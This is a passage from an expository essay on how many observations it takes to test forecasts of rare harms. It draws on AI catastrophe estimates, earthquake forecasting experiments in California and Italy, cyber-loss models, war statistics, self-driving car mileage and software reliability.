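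G's overestimates are also fairly small. The true probabilities below the floor average 0.5%, so G's 1% is typically about twice the true probability. It is much easier to detect the error of someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. By the rule of three, about 300 such questions without an event would be enough to reject the 1%. Systematic overestimation of tail risks is undetectable only in records with too few questions about them, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it is "simply empirically undetectable".

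### Whether scoring rewards high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring penalizes underestimates of tiny risks far more than overestimates. Their example is the log score, which gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at zero probability happens. They say an unsure forecaster should therefore report the higher end of the plausible range.

The infinite penalty applies only to a forecast of exactly zero. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% loses an average of 0.0067 per question in log score compared with a forecast of 0.1%, while a forecast of 0.01% loses 0.0014. The tenfold overestimate therefore loses nearly five times as much as the tenfold underestimate. An underestimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 2,300 to lose as much on average as the tenfold overestimate. Overestimates lose a little on almost every question, whereas the whole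 loss from an underestimate comes on the rare questions where an event happens.

A second footnote in the essay makes the argument more carefully. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their beliefs, which can be well above the median. Suppose someone thinks a risk is between 0.01% and 1%, with every tenfold range equally plausible. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 0.21%. The higher figure isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability this person should use when deciding what to bet or how much to spend on prevention.

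Organisers can also design a scoring rule specifically for rare events. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes one for earthquakes. A forecaster who gives probability *q* scores 1 − *q* whatever happens, plus ln *q* (a negative number) if there is an earthquake. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by almost a tenth if there is no earthquake, but makes the loss much smaller if there is one. At small probabilities, the gap between two forecasters' scores is almost the same under this rule as under the log score, so F would not overtake G any sooner.

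### Scarce questions and unique events

The reworked argument is statistically weaker but still strong in practice, because a thousand suitable questions are hard to find. Each must have a true probability below 1% and a clear outcome within a few years, and the events should not share causes. Disputes would also matter. At the 0.31% rate found in prediction markets, 1,080 questions would produce about three disputed outcomes, compared with about five real events.

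Skill may also not carry over from one type of question to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's election record is no reason to believe this. Similarly, F might prove better than G on a thousand questions about company bankruptcies and dam failures and still have no skill at forecasting extinction. Adding more questions of the same type would not make the record more relevant to extinction.

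Supporters of these forecasts reply that people who refuse to give numbers still estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is an estimate without a number. Words such as "negligible" also mean different things to different people. On this view, probabilities are useful because they show where people disagree and what would change their minds, and because forecasts on shorter-term questions can reveal who understands AI better.

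Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried forecaster puts it at 10%. They also forecast whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day within an agreed period, and the sceptic says 1% while the worried forecaster says 80%. Such a shutdown would favour the worried forecaster by 80 to 1 on that question, and its absence would favour the sceptic by about 5 to 1.

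Even an attack might not bring their estimates of catastrophe close together. The sceptic's estimate of one in a million must already account for the 1% chance of an attack, so an attack could raise it at most 100-fold, to one in 10,000. That is still a thousandth of the worried forecaster's original 10%. The reply makes a good case for registering such questions along with the updates each answer would cause, but it doesn't show that either estimate of catastrophe is accurate.

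### Luck between close forecasters

Distinguishing forecasters of similar skill takes many questions, even when the events are common. MacKay considers a forecaster whose probabilities are always wrong by ten percentage points, on questions where the true probabilities are near 50%. Over 100 questions, this forecaster has about a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities, and over 400 the chance falls to about 2%. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting contest in the University of York's mathematics department by 0.002 in average Brier score, ahead of a colleague who had submitted the bookmakers' odds. MacKay attributes the win to luck, because a convincing margin would have been about 0.02.

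Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate the number of questions for a benchmark in which AI agents forecast events traded on Polymarket. An agent's edge is how much better its average Brier score is than that of the market price. If the agent and the market typically differ by 15 percentage points on events near 50%, the number of predictions that gives an 80% chance of detecting an edge α at the 5% level is

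$$n\approx\frac{0.139}{\alpha^2}$$

Detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 predictions. Detecting edges between 0.003 and 0.008, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used in simulations of leading AI models, takes 2,200 to 15,500. They have not yet published live results, so these smaller edges are assumptions about how closely such models would compete.

The general version of their formula requires surprisingly few predictions for rare events. If the market probability is 1% and an agent correctly forecasts 0.1%, the formula requires only about 305 predictions. But the expected number of events among them is 0.3, so the test result would usually be based on a record with no events.

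### Counting exceedances

Coelho (2026), an independent researcher, explains in the preprint *Comparing tail forecasts* why such a record can mislead. The paper deals with forecasts of ranges, such as an interval that should contain tomorrow's electricity price 99% of the time. The score penalizes forecasters for the width of their interval and adds a further penalty if the outcome falls outside it. If the outcome falls inside both forecasters' intervals, their scores differ only by the difference in widths, which was known beforehand, so only a miss, or exceedance, provides new information.

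The number of exceedances is therefore the effective sample size. Ten thousand rounds of 99% intervals produce little more than a hundred exceedances. Coelho proves that, for some pairs of forecasters, every valid test needs no fewer exceedances as they become rarer, so it must run for more rounds. In simulations with one interval deliberately too narrow, the preprint's method typically needed between 191 and 237 exceedances to detect the worse forecaster, whether the correct interval should have missed 20% of the time or 0.5%.

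A yes-or-no question about a rare harm is similar, although the preprint doesn't cover that case. If the harm doesn't occur, the forecaster who gave the lower probability gains a small amount that anyone could have calculated in advance. A test must account for how likely that outcome was anyway.

The Diebold–Mariano test, the standard method for comparing forecasts, can fail when probabilities are small. It divides the average score difference by its estimated standard error and assumes the result follows a bell curve. In a run without exceedances, the less cautious forecaster scores better by a similar small amount in almost every round. The estimated standard error is therefore tiny, and the advantage looks highly significant.

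Suppose the true probability for each of the 305 questions is 0.55%, halfway between the market's forecast and the agent's, so that both have the same expected Brier score. There is a 19% chance that no events occur. The agent then scores better than the market by exactly the same amount on every question, so the estimated error is zero and the test shows the agent to be better. The test would therefore give this false result at least 19% of the time, although its stated error rate is 5%.

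Coelho found the same bias in simulations of two equally good forecasters. The test should have favoured the one with narrower intervals 2.5% of the time. With 250 rounds of 99% intervals, it did so 12% of the time when outcomes followed a bell curve and 18.6% when extreme outcomes were more common. The error rate was more than double its nominal level whenever fewer than 25 exceedances were expected. Two standard small-sample corrections helped little. A bootstrap version of the test, which estimates the statistic's distribution by repeatedly resampling the data, removed most of the bias.

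Stock market data provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Coelho compared six models of large losses on seven stock indices, using 250-day windows and a 97.5% level. When the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted it in 18.4% of cases, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious one. At the 99% level, the gap was similar but only borderline significant.

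A further problem arises if forecasters also predict how bad the worst outcomes will be. Without assumptions about the distribution of losses, a test can show that the forecaster who predicted smaller losses was worse, but not that this forecaster was better, because a single enormous loss, too rare to have appeared in the data, could reverse the ranking. Ruling this out would require the registration to state a maximum loss in advance. That is easy for an investment that can lose only the money put into it, but much harder for a pandemic.

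### Tests that can stop at any time

People who follow a forecasting contest will want to check the scores as results come in. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated an ordinary 5% test on 600 forecasts. When they also checked it after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rose to about 12%.

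One proposal is to use e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 unit, bets against the hypothesis, and reinvests everything after each forecast. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. A tester can therefore check after every forecast and reject the hypothesis if the e-value reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

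The likelihood ratio used to test models A and B is an e-value, but Henzi and Ziegel's comparison of scores tests a broader hypothesis. Suppose forecaster A always says 1% and forecaster B always says 0.1%. The hypothesis is that A's log score is at least as good as B's on average, which is true whenever the real probability is above about 0.39%. An e-value for this hypothesis must therefore allow for a true probability of 0.39% as well as one of 1%. If the gambler bets that the true probability is 0.1%, each quiet observation multiplies the total by (1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0039), or about 1.003. The total takes about 1,025 quiet observations to reach 20, compared with 331 for the likelihood ratio. Evidence that 0.1% explains the record better than 1% therefore comes much sooner than evidence that B's forecasts score better on average.

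The gambler has to choose a probability to bet on, and a poor choice slows the test but doesn't invalidate it. In general, e-values detect real differences less often than ordinary tests with the same amount of data. They also work less well when outcomes take a long time to arrive. If forecasters make a new ten-year forecast every year, nine others are still open whenever a result comes in. The test can stop safely only if the evidence would still be strong enough after the worst possible outcomes of all nine.

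Coelho measured a similar trade-off between speed and reliability by comparing an anytime-valid method with the Diebold–Mariano test on seven sets of interval forecasts. At the 99% level, the Diebold–Mariano test found 49 significant differences in the first half of the data, and 90% of them matched the results in the second half. The anytime-valid method found only 15, but all of them matched.

### Judging only the disasters

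Comparing forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards whoever gives the highest probabilities. People naturally make this comparison after a disaster, when they look for those who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues analysed this problem in 2017 and called it the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose F answers 0.5% to 1,000 questions whose true probability is 0.5%, and an alarmist answers 50% to all of them. Five of the events happen. On those five, the alarmist's average log score is −0.69 and F's is −5.30, so the alarmist looks far better. Over all 1,000 questions, the alarmist's total is −693 and F's is about −31. Judging only the events that did not happen has the opposite bias, favouring someone who always says zero.

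Henzi and Ziegel, citing Lerch and colleagues, state the rule that avoids both biases. Evaluators may select questions using information that was available when the forecasts were made, but not using the outcomes. They may therefore restrict the comparison of F and G to questions where G's forecast is 1%, because that forecast is known before the outcome. They may also add questions about power grids after a failed cyberattack, provided that the new forecasts are made after the attack too. Investigators of a disaster may find that someone gave a good explanation of how it would happen, but to measure that person's skill they must also collect the person's warnings about disasters that never happened.

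## Field tests in seismology, cyber risk and the study of war

Since 2006, seismologists have run experiments in which they record every forecast before the earthquakes occur and score all of them, including forecasts for places where no earthquake follows. These experiments mostly cover moderate earthquakes, because the shaking that matters for building codes is too rare to test directly.

### Twenty-five events in 12,000 years

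Engineers commonly design ordinary buildings for shaking that a site should experience once every 475 years on average, or a 10% chance in 50 years. Hazard studies estimate how strong that shaking will be, and they can conflict. France had three national studies within eight years, and their differences caused controversy when officials had to turn hazard maps into zoning rules. Beauval, Bard and colleagues (2008), in *Can Strong-Motion Observations be Used to Constrain Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Estimates?*, examined whether recordings of actual shaking could settle such disputes.

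Under the Poisson assumption, a count of *N* events has a standard error of about √*N*, so the relative error of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{\sqrt N}{N}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

Reducing the error to 20% therefore requires 25 events. At one event every 475 years, that takes 11,875 years, which Beauval and colleagues round to 12,000. It would take 25 years if the shaking came annually, and 250,000 years if it came once in 10,000 years. Testing in a more earthquake-prone region does not shorten the wait, because the 475-year shaking there is stronger but, by definition, just as rare.

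Even to favour a return period of 4,750 years over one of 475 years by 20 to 1, a test would need about 1,600 quiet years. Neither wait is practical, since instruments have recorded strong shaking only since the early 1930s.

Forty years of recordings at one site can give the rate of shaking with an error of 20% only if the shaking occurs at least once every 1.6 years on average. At a station in the French Alps that opened in 1996, Beauval and colleagues could estimate rates to within 30% only for accelerations up to 0.001 g, a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. At another Alpine site, they calculated that the acceleration reached or exceeded once every 500 years on average was 0.17 g. Longer records at El Centro in California and Lefkada in Greece extended the testable range to about 0.1 g.

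Written records of earthquakes go back centuries and can be used to test predicted earthquake rates, but Beauval and colleagues found that these rates are only indirectly connected to predicted shaking. They divided the area around the Alpine site into cells 7 km wide and calculated how much each cell's earthquakes contributed to the hazard. The important contributions came from earthquakes that recur in their own cell only once every 6,000 to 400,000 years. The hazard at the site is the sum of many such small contributions, and it also depends on a formula that estimates the shaking from each earthquake. A good forecast of earthquakes could therefore still lead to a wrong estimate of the shaking at a building.

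### Lodging, binning and scoring

The first large experiment came from a Californian working group called Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM). The group encouraged seismologists to submit competing models because it expected to learn more from them than from a single consensus model (Bray and Schoenberg, 2013, *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting*). The modellers could use only data from before 2006, and their forecasts covered the five years to 1 January 2011.

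The organisers divided California into squares of 0.1° of latitude by 0.1° of longitude, about 10 km across, and grouped earthquakes in each square into magnitude steps of 0.1, starting at 4.95. Each forecast gave the number of earthquakes expected in every square at every magnitude step, and most of these numbers were tiny fractions.

If a forecast expects $\lambda_j$ earthquakes in bin *j* and $n_j$ occur, its log-likelihood is

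$$\ln L=\sum_j\left(n_j\ln\lambda_j-\lambda_j-\ln n_j!\right)$$

Subtracting one forecast's total from another's gives the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. Each earthquake favours the forecast that predicted more earthquakes in its bin. If the two forecasts predict the same number of earthquakes overall, the quiet bins cancel out and all the evidence comes from where the earthquakes happen and how large they are.

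Such a test can take much less time than the test of models A and B, which differ only in how often the harm occurs. Two seismologists may agree that a region will have 15 earthquakes in a decade but disagree a hundredfold about how likely one is in particular places. A single earthquake in one of those places then gives a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 between their forecasts. Proponents of A and B could shorten their test somewhat by also registering where and how the harm would occur, but they would still have to wait for it to happen.

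The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international successor to RELM, took over the Californian forecasts and set up testing centres in the United States, Switzerland, Japan and New Zealand. Its standard tests compare the real earthquake record with thousands of records simulated from a forecast, checking the number, locations and magnitudes of the earthquakes separately. A forecast fails if the real record is very unusual among the simulated ones.

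### A decade in Italy

CSEP launched its Italian experiment on 1 August 2009 with 18 five-year and ten-year forecasts. While waiting for new earthquakes, Werner, Zechar and colleagues used past ones to test the 12 forecasts whose rates did not depend on the starting date (*Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, 2010). The modellers had already used some of the same data, so the test was informative mainly when a forecast failed it.

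The exercise quickly revealed that several teams had calibrated their models on a different magnitude scale from the one used in the experiment, so they predicted too many earthquakes. Without the exercise, the organisers would have spent years testing forecasts that contained this error. Instead, they invited a second round of submissions and received 15 revised forecasts and two new ones.

Werner and colleagues also found that Italian earthquakes cluster far more than the Poisson assumption allows. Between 1907 and 2006, an average decade had 17.1 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. Under the Poisson assumption, the variance of the ten-year counts should also have been about 17, but it was 64.5, 3.8 times as large. The experiment counted aftershocks, which probably explains much of the excess.

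Statisticians call this factor of 3.8 the design effect, and it multiplies the number of observations a test needs. Estimating the Italian rate to within 20% would take 25 earthquakes, or about 15 years, if earthquakes were independent, but about 55 years with this much clustering. The 55-year figure is rough because it relies on a variance estimated from only ten decades.

Clustering also caused false failures. None of the six forecasts on the correct scale passed the Poisson test of earthquake numbers in all five decades from 1957 to 2006. When Werner and colleagues used a distribution with a larger variance, all six passed in every decade. The change was fairer to the forecasts but made a wrong rate harder to detect.

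The location test was much more decisive. Three forecasts relied on the idea that large earthquakes start in locked patches of faults, which modellers can identify from a relative shortage of small earthquakes. These forecasts gave almost no chance of an earthquake in about half of Italy. In two of them, the expected number of earthquakes per square there over five years was about a hundred-millionth, compared with about a thousandth if the expected earthquakes were spread evenly over the map.

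An earthquake in one of those squares reduced these two forecasts' scores by a factor of about 100,000 relative to the even map. To make up for it, they would need five other earthquakes in squares where they had beaten the even map tenfold. Between 1998 and 2002, both failed because of a single magnitude 5.4 earthquake off the north coast of Sicily, although most of the ten earthquakes in that period occurred where they had expected more than the even map did.

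Italy's official reference model assigned zero probability to earthquakes above magnitude 6.25 in part of western Sicily, where an earthquake of magnitude 6.39 had killed several hundred people in January 1968. The model's logarithmic score for that decade was therefore minus infinity.

The magnitude test hardly separated the forecasts. None failed it over any period from 5 to 57 years. Four failed over the full 106 years, largely because they had underestimated the chance of earthquakes above magnitude 7, three of which occurred. That result is uncertain because the older data are less reliable. Decades of data could therefore reveal a bad map but provide almost no evidence about the most destructive earthquakes.

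The results from new earthquakes agreed with much of this earlier test. Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective CSEP Evaluation of 1‐Day, 3‐Month, and 5‐Yr Earthquake Forecasts for Italy*, found that the best five-year models used data on faults and historical earthquakes. Models that relied on modern instrumental records and on local differences in the proportion of small earthquakes did poorly.

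In *Evaluation of a decade-long prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, 2024), models that used fault information and more than a century of earthquake records again performed best. The ranking remained stable over time, and Iturrieta and colleagues conclude that ten years can be enough to begin separating good forecasts from poor ones. However, even the best forecast had an important flaw, because none adequately reproduced how earthquakes cluster in space.

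### More sites

Recording at many sites at once can shorten an earthquake test. Beauval and colleagues calculate that 800 sites with 15 years of recordings each would provide the 12,000 site-years needed to test predictions of shaking with a 475-year return period. They build on a method that Steven Ward published in 1995, which groups sites with the same predicted probability. If each site in a group has a predicted 10% chance of strong shaking within 50 years, about 10% of the sites should experience it in that time.

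This assumes that the sites are reasonably independent, but one earthquake can shake many of them. If each strong earthquake exceeded the threshold at ten sites, for example, 25 exceedances would come from only two or three earthquakes, and the error in the rate would be about 63% instead of 20%. Reducing the error to 20% would take 8,000 equally correlated sites, or 150 years at the original 800.

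Pooling also assumes that differences between sites can stand in for differences over time at one site. Local geology makes this doubtful, because the ground under a station may consistently amplify or weaken the shaking. A prediction that is accurate on average across 800 sites may still be too low for every site on soft soil, which matters to someone deciding how strong one building should be.

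### Smaller earthquakes

The other way is to lower the minimum magnitude at which an earthquake counts. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes at or above a given magnitude falls by a factor of $10^b$ for each additional unit of magnitude, and *b* is usually close to 1. Lowering the cutoff by one unit therefore gives about ten times as many events.

In *Residual Analysis Methods for Space-Time Point Processes*, Clements, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer (2011) lowered the magnitude cutoff for testing the RELM forecasts from 4.95 to 3.95 because too few earthquakes had reached the original cutoff. This gave them 142 earthquakes from January 2006 to September 2009. They used each model's own law to work out how many of these smaller earthquakes it should have predicted.

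Three five-year models all predicted too many earthquakes. A comparison by location was more useful. At almost every place where an earthquake occurred, a model that smoothed the map of past earthquakes did better than another model that was also built from past earthquakes. The second model seemed better mainly near known faults that happened to have no earthquakes during the test.

It is unclear whether the excess of predicted earthquakes reflects a fault in the original forecasts, because a model might have had the right number of earthquakes above magnitude 4.95 but the wrong law for extending that number down to 3.95. The law is also known to vary by area. For most of California, the first model used a *b* of 0.95, which gives about 9 times as many earthquakes above 3.95 as above 4.95. For a small geothermal area it used 1.94, which gives about 87 times as many.

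Lower magnitude cutoffs allow very large tests. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, a preprint, evaluates 27 models that produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018. The test included 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. The newer models did better, as did those calibrated on smaller earthquakes.

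Those 597 earthquakes are good evidence about moderate earthquakes, but using them to estimate the rate of destructive ones assumes that the law holds at much higher magnitudes. Suppose a region has 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. If *b* is 1.1, fewer than one of them should reach magnitude 7, but if *b* is 0.7, between three and four should. Both values are plausible, and the Italian models based on locked faults treated them as normal local variation. If the law changes between magnitudes 5 and 7, more earthquakes near magnitude 5 would not show which value applies near magnitude 7.

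The law has held up reasonably well so far. Even with 106 years of data, Werner and colleagues could not reject a *b* of 1 throughout Italy. With that value, about 1.6 of the 183 earthquakes in the record should have reached magnitude 7, but three did. A difference this large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time, so the law could easily be wrong by a factor of two about the rate of the largest earthquakes without the record showing it. Most social and technological harms have no law with nearly as much support.

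### Molchan's criticism

Molchan (2011), in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models*, argues that the bins are too small for the tests. These experiments usually have a few tens of earthquakes spread over thousands of bins, so nearly every bin contains none or one. A likelihood test can then be inconsistent, meaning that it can keep accepting a wrong model however many earthquakes occur.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a forecast puts half of all earthquakes in region X and a quarter each in regions Y and Z, which are the same size, but half actually occur in X, half in Y and none in Z. The forecast gives an earthquake in Y the same probability as one in Z, so the average score is exactly what it would be if the forecast were correct. A test based only on that score will not detect that Z is empty, even after a million earthquakes in tiny separate bins. Counting the earthquakes in each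 region would reveal the problem.

Molchan also shows how tests comparing two models can contradict each other. Suppose the models agree everywhere except in two areas. One model puts 1.9% of earthquakes in the first area and 0.1% in the second, and the other model reverses these figures. If 300 earthquakes occur and each area gets three, the result would be very unusual under either model, and a test would reject whichever model it started from in favour of the other. CSEP researchers encountered this contradiction with real forecasts.

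Bray and Schoenberg describe a related confusion from RELM. One of five models gave the observed earthquakes the highest likelihood but did worst on a test of whether a model's likelihood was as high as its own forecast implied it should be. Each model faced a different standard, so the test results could not rank the models.

Molchan recommends larger bins that contain enough earthquakes to count, with boundaries that make physical sense. Another option is to measure directly how far the observed distribution of earthquakes is from the predicted one. Both lose some detail, but they make the result depend less on the doubtful assumption that earthquakes in neighbouring bins are independent.

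The objection applies when a test is supposed to certify a model on its own, not when the likelihood ratio is used to choose between A and B and one of them is true. Those registering a test of A against B should therefore check separately whether the winner fits the record, and should allow the test to reject both.

### Forty more years of cyber losses

Insurers classify cyber incidents by type, such as data breaches or extortion, partly to help predict how expensive they will be. In *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024) tested whether seven classification schemes improved these predictions. They fitted models on five years of data at a time, then scored forecasts of the following year's losses, covering 1,380 losses over nine years. Most schemes did no better than a model with no classification, or one that assigned incidents to types at random.

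The failure to find a difference could have meant that the schemes were useless or that the test was too weak. To find out which, Malavasi and colleagues simulated losses from the model that had arguably done best, which combines the type of attack with the importance of the victim's industry. They drew 10,000 samples of each size and recorded how often the test detected that model's advantage over a model with no classification.

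For every possible size of loss, the score compares the predicted probability of a loss below that size with what happened. One version weights all sizes equally, and the others give extra weight to small, middling or large losses. The table shows how often each version detected the better model.

| Losses in the sample | Equal weight | Small losses | Middling losses | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
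| 20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 41% |
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Malavasi and colleagues estimate that the test with equal weights would need another 40 to 50 years of data at the current pace. They call this absurdly long, because cyber risk will have changed completely by then. The estimate may be too low, since the test never succeeded with 5,000 losses and 50 more years would bring the total to only about 9,000.

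Weighting helped because the two models differed mainly at the extremes, and variation elsewhere obscured that difference in an equally weighted score. Weighting focuses the test on the part of the forecast where the models disagree, but adds no new information about rare events. Similarly, the comparison of forecasters F and G needed only the questions below 1%.

The power figures for large losses are probably too high, however, because the simulated losses came from the model that the test was supposed to favour. The simulation implied near-certain success with 100 losses. But with real data and extra weight on large losses, the same model beat the unclassified one in only two of the nine years, although most years had at least 100 losses. Under the same weighting, its lead over random classification was not statistically significant even over all 1,380 losses.

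Researchers also need to register their choice of weights in advance, so that they can't try all four versions and report the most favourable. For a test of catastrophic losses, extra weight on large losses is easy to justify beforehand, even though the simulation gave quicker results with extra weight on small ones.

### How long a peace must last

Wars between states have been less deadly since 1945 than in the three decades before. Some scholars see this "long peace" as evidence that large wars have become less likely, for reasons such as nuclear deterrence, trade or the spread of democracy. Aaron Clauset tested the claim in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003.

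Clauset built models in which the risk of war never changes and used them to simulate alternative histories. The simulations often produced long quiet periods, as well as bursts of violence like the one that included the two world wars. He concluded that the post-war pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant change.

If "large" means the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars, a large war began every 7.5 years on average. Suppose that under a rival model the rate halved in 1945. By a rough calculation, a sequential test with 5% error rates would take about 130 years on average if the rate had halved, and about 100 if it had not. Large wars on this definition are far more frequent than the catastrophes in A and B, but the test still takes this long because a twofold difference in rates is much harder to detect than a tenfold one.

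With the same assumed rates, a 5% test on the 81 years since 1945 would have only about a 55% chance of detecting a real halving of the risk. Clauset's lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence against the long peace, and a government would be unwise to treat it as proof that deterrence or trade has achieved nothing.

Starting the count in 1945 makes the evidence for a decline in war look stronger than it is. Scholars chose that date knowing that the deadliest war in the record had just ended, and almost any period looks peaceful in comparison. Registering the hypothesis today would avoid this bias, but the count of quiet years would restart from zero.

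## Controlled tests that replace years with exposure

Engineers can test a car or a computer program as many times as their budget allows, whereas nobody can rerun the years since 1945 to see how often large wars break out. If a harm can occur in any mile or any run, a large enough test can collect in months the exposure that one car or one copy of a program would take centuries to accumulate. Such a test measures a failure rate per mile or per run, but an annual probability also depends on the number of miles or runs in a year.

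### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same rate, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would fall to 5% at

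$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

If a fleet drove that distance without a death, we could say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This is the rule of three with miles in place of years. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Real fleets will have some deaths, and more ambitious claims take more miles to test. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three claims at 95% confidence, with the time the same hundred cars would need to drive those miles.

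| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

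Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test that counts injuries needs about a seventieth of the miles of one that counts deaths. If self-driving cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show that they had a lower death rate.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's calculation, like similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, relies on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without a bell curve. It also doesn't change the 11 billion figure much, since a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for a bell curve to be reasonably accurate.

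The choice of formula matters more for very safe cars. For a fleet with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, the bell-curve formula gives a test distance of only about 70 million miles. But human drivers have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death, so a test with no deaths would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles, with at most one death allowed.

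### What driverless fleets have logged

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance in RAND's first calculation. Waymo says this is still too short to show a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths as a separate category.

In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo put the 2024 US rate at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance. The chance of none would be about 4%, just low enough for significance, but the chance of at most one would be 16%, so a single death would make the result non-significant. The national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

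The same miles are more than enough to measure less severe outcomes. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

An independent study found a smaller advantage on a broader measure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Companies must report much smaller bumps than people typically report to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them. They judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles on public roads met this standard.

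More than 200 million of Waymo's miles came after the end of 2024, when the IIHS data stop. At that pace, driving the 11 billion miles would take roughly 75 years instead of 500. But the fleet drove these miles carrying passengers on public roads, so most of the evidence came after the decision to release the cars. Kalra and Paddock expected this problem and recommended pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

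The conditions in which the miles are driven also matter. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a short reply by Martyn Thomas (2016) on a safety mailing list, points out that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often. Scanlon and colleagues describe a company in San Francisco that first tested its cars in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove mostly in areas where the human crash rate was more than 30% above the average. A fixed benchmark would have made the cars look too safe at first and too dangerous later.

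The product also changes during the test. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. A serious fault in the newest version could therefore be hard to see in the total of 271.3 million miles.

### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

American roads have about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour. Some safety-critical systems must meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which is about 270 times lower. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* that requirements like this prompted their earlier work on whether anyone could show that software met them.

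Demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, by the same formula as for the cars. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the program, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once. If the program fails and programmers correct it, the new version has no test hours of its own. They can count the old version's hours only by assuming that the correction introduced nothing worse.

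Reliability growth models extrapolate from the way failures become less frequent as programmers remove faults. The NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) found that these models still need far too much testing.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can still work when another fails. It assumes that the versions fail independently. If two independent versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one in a hundred of the first version's failures comes from a situation that also makes the second fail, they fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Ruling out such an overlap by testing takes as long as testing the combined system directly.

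Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that the required reliability is often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating it than achieving it.

A good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an observer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, and then sees a program run for a year without failing, they should expect a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next year. A much stronger claim of reliability must rest on something besides the record, such as a mathematical proof about the program or confidence in the people who wrote it.

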